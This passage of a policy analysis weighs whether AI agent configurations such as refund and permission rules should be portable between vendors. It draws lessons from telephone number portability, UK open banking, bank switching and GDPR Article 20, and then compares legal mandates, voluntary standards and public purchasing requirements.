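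A telephone number is easy to move because it contains no instructions. Every network already used the same digits and could find where to send each call in a shared database. The rules also bound the whole industry, so a new company couldn't accept a customer's number and then connect callers to somebody else. The Data Act doesn't similarly prevent an agent platform from accepting a refund rule and applying it differently.

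Phone number portability also helped criminals. In "port-out" fraud, someone impersonates a customer, moves the customer's number to another phone company and intercepts the codes that protect the customer's bank account. An agent's configuration would also be valuable to a thief, so a vendor should verify the requester's identity before exporting it.

### Open banking

Open banking lets customers share their account data with other companies, or have those companies start payments, without handing over a password. A customer might use it to see accounts from three banks in one app. The app requests access, the customer approves it with each bank, and the banks send the data through a programming interface.

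In 2017 the UK's competition authority ordered the nine largest banks to set up and pay for a body that would write a common standard. The service began in January 2018 and had about 15 million active users by July 2025. An EU directive also required access from 2018 but didn't prescribe a single interface, and several standards emerged. In a 2023 review, the European Commission called the results mixed and noted problems with the quality of banks' interfaces. The comparison favours a single standard with a body responsible for making it work, although British and continental banking differ in other ways.

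Open banking seems to have encouraged new competitors. Tania Babina and colleagues found that investment in financial technology companies rose in countries that adopted open banking policies. In their model, all customers who share their data to get advice benefit, but some who share it to get credit pay more because lenders can identify riskier borrowers. Lenders may also treat a refusal to share data as a bad sign. A customer of an AI agent might face similar pressure if an insurer or vendor demanded the agent's full incident logs.

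Who should pay is still disputed. The British order made the large banks fund the common body and provide basic access for free. In the United States, JPMorgan Chase negotiated fees with data companies in 2025 while regulators reconsidered a rule that would have banned such fees.

Most of this involves sharing data while the customer stays with the bank, which is closer to interoperability than to switching. Britain's Current Account Switch Service, which banks launched in 2013 under government pressure, is a better comparison for changing vendors. The new bank moves the customer's regular payments within seven working days and closes the old account. If something goes wrong, the new bank refunds any resulting charges. Customers switch about a million accounts a year this way.

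Regular payments are instructions, so they resemble a permission policy more than a telephone number does. An order to pay 500 pounds on the first of each month works the same way after a customer switches banks, because British banks use the same payment systems. The refund guarantee also gives the new bank a reason to check its work. An agent vendor could similarly promise to test a new customer's rules and cover losses from any it misread.

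### Article 20 of the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right to data portability since May 2018. Under Article 20, a person can ask an organisation for the personal data they have provided to it and receive that data in a structured, commonly used and machine-readable format. They can also have it sent directly to another organisation where this is technically feasible. The right applies to data processed by automated means on the basis of consent or a contract.

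It belongs only to people, so a retailer can't use it to recover a refund policy. It also generally doesn't cover what a company has inferred about someone.

People have made little use of the GDPR's right to data portability, and in 2020 the European Commission concluded that its potential was still largely unrealised. Janis Wong and Tristan Henderson had tested the right by sending 230 requests to different organisations. They received data in many formats, some of which didn't meet the regulation's requirements.

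Better files would solve only part of the problem. Article 20 doesn't require another service to import the data, and a recital says that organisations needn't adopt compatible systems. A person might download ten years of social media posts and find no competitor that can use them. Their friends would also still be on the old service. Many people may not want to move, so low use doesn't prove that the right is worthless. But it suggests that the Data Act could also be little used, because the Act gives a retailer stronger help with leaving but likewise doesn't require the new platform to import the file.

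### Why the results differed

| What moves | How simple it is | Who set the format | Who paid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toll-free number | Ten digits and a database entry | The industry's numbering plan, with a shared database that regulators required | Telephone companies, and indirectly their customers | Lower margins |
| UK bank data | Standard records such as payments and balances | A body that the nine largest banks had to create | Mainly those banks | Millions of users and new services |
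| Personal data under Article 20 | Anything from one address to years of posts | Each organisation | Mostly the organisation that exports the data | Little use |
| Agent configuration under the Data Act | Rules that depend on tools, people and models | Each vendor, until a common standard exists | The old vendor pays for the export; the customer pays for rewriting and testing | Too early to judge |

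The successful schemes moved simpler things and had better institutions behind them, so four cases can't show which mattered more. Simplicity alone isn't enough, since toll-free numbers were just as simple before 1993 and customers couldn't keep them when they changed carriers. For agents, a law could probably make the amount in a refund rule easy to transfer. A requirement like "a supervisor must approve" would be harder to transfer because it depends on the new product's approval process.

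Testing needs more attention than it has had in most of these laws. If a telephone number is transferred incorrectly, calls fail and the customer soon complains, but a refund rule weakened in the transfer might let an agent approve bad payments for months before anyone notices. A portability law for agents would therefore do more for safety if it also required vendors to provide a test environment and keep the old service available until the customer had finished testing.

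### The case for a mandate

The vendors with the most locked-in customers have the least reason to make leaving easy. Smaller vendors could voluntarily adopt a common format, but that would only help customers move among those vendors. A legal duty could bring in the large vendors too. It could also protect shoppers, who don't take part in the retailer's negotiations with the vendor.

Europe first tried a voluntary approach to cloud switching, with a 2018 regulation that encouraged providers to write codes of conduct. The European Parliament and Council of the EU later cited the codes' limited uptake as a reason for the Data Act. Cloud standards that an official project had identified by 2016 also attracted few users. In American health care, vendors had shown little sign of voluntarily giving up contractual secrecy before rules under the Cures Act ended it.

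Lawmakers could mandate portability without prescribing a format. They could require vendors to provide a complete export, document every field and default, and give advance notice of what they will withhold. This would cost vendors relatively little, and a model could help translate the files. The documentation would also reveal unwritten defaults such as "deny unlisted actions".

Requiring one common format would be riskier in 2026. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification was still in preview, and two versions with the same number gave different verdicts. If lawmakers had chosen it in June, vendors might have had to support a design that was about to change. A stronger duty to reproduce the old agent's behaviour would be even harder to meet, because the new vendor can't inspect the old vendor's guardrail model.

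Haste also causes problems. European industry confederations warned in a letter about the Omnibus, quoted by Simmons & Simmons, that "time pressure leads to unresolved legal questions". They were lobbying to ease their members' duties, but the uncertainty about which software the Data Act covers supports their point.

### The case for voluntary standards

Voluntary standards can change as soon as their developers find a mistake. They also let companies discover which parts of a policy work across products before those parts become compulsory. No law required vendors to adopt MCP, but it spread to the leading AI products within about a year because vendors wanted their agents to use more tools.

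AAVIT's *digital omnibus*, a statement from a Czech industry association, favours voluntary frameworks for data sharing between businesses. It argues that they can better protect trade secrets, investment in innovation and companies' confidence. That argument applies much better to a vendor's trained guardrail model than to a refund limit the customer wrote.

The success of MCP is also imperfect evidence that vendors will support portable safety configurations, because vendors gain from open tool connections but may lose customers who can export their rules. Voluntary work on portability is likely to make the most progress where vendors expect to win more customers than they lose.

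### Requiring portability through public purchasing

Governments can also require portability in their own contracts. Only vendors that want government business have to comply, but an agency can change its requirements without new legislation. US agencies used their purchasing power to make computer suppliers' systems more compatible. In 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to protect themselves against lock-in when they buy AI, including through contract terms on the portability of data and models. The European Parliament and Council of the EU refer cloud customers to the Commission's guidance on public procurement and to its standard contract clauses.

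In 2005, Massachusetts told its agencies to save office documents in open formats and initially left Microsoft's format off its list of approved ones. Microsoft submitted its format to a standards body that year, and Massachusetts accepted it in 2007. The state had helped persuade a dominant vendor to document its format, but it ended up with two competing standards.

Before awarding a contract for AI agents, a public buyer could ask bidders to demonstrate portability rather than just promise it. It could give each bidder 20 sample rules to export from its product, have a second vendor load the export, and run the same conformance tests on both products. The buyer would learn which rules still worked after the transfer and how much work the rest needed.

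Private customers could benefit too, since a vendor that builds an export function for a government can offer it to everyone at little extra cost. But a vendor might include it only in an expensive public-sector edition, and agencies may waive the requirement for a product they badly want. The tests also take staff time, which a small town may not have. A national purchasing body could test each product once and publish the results, so towns would need to repeat only the tests that depend on their own tools and staff.
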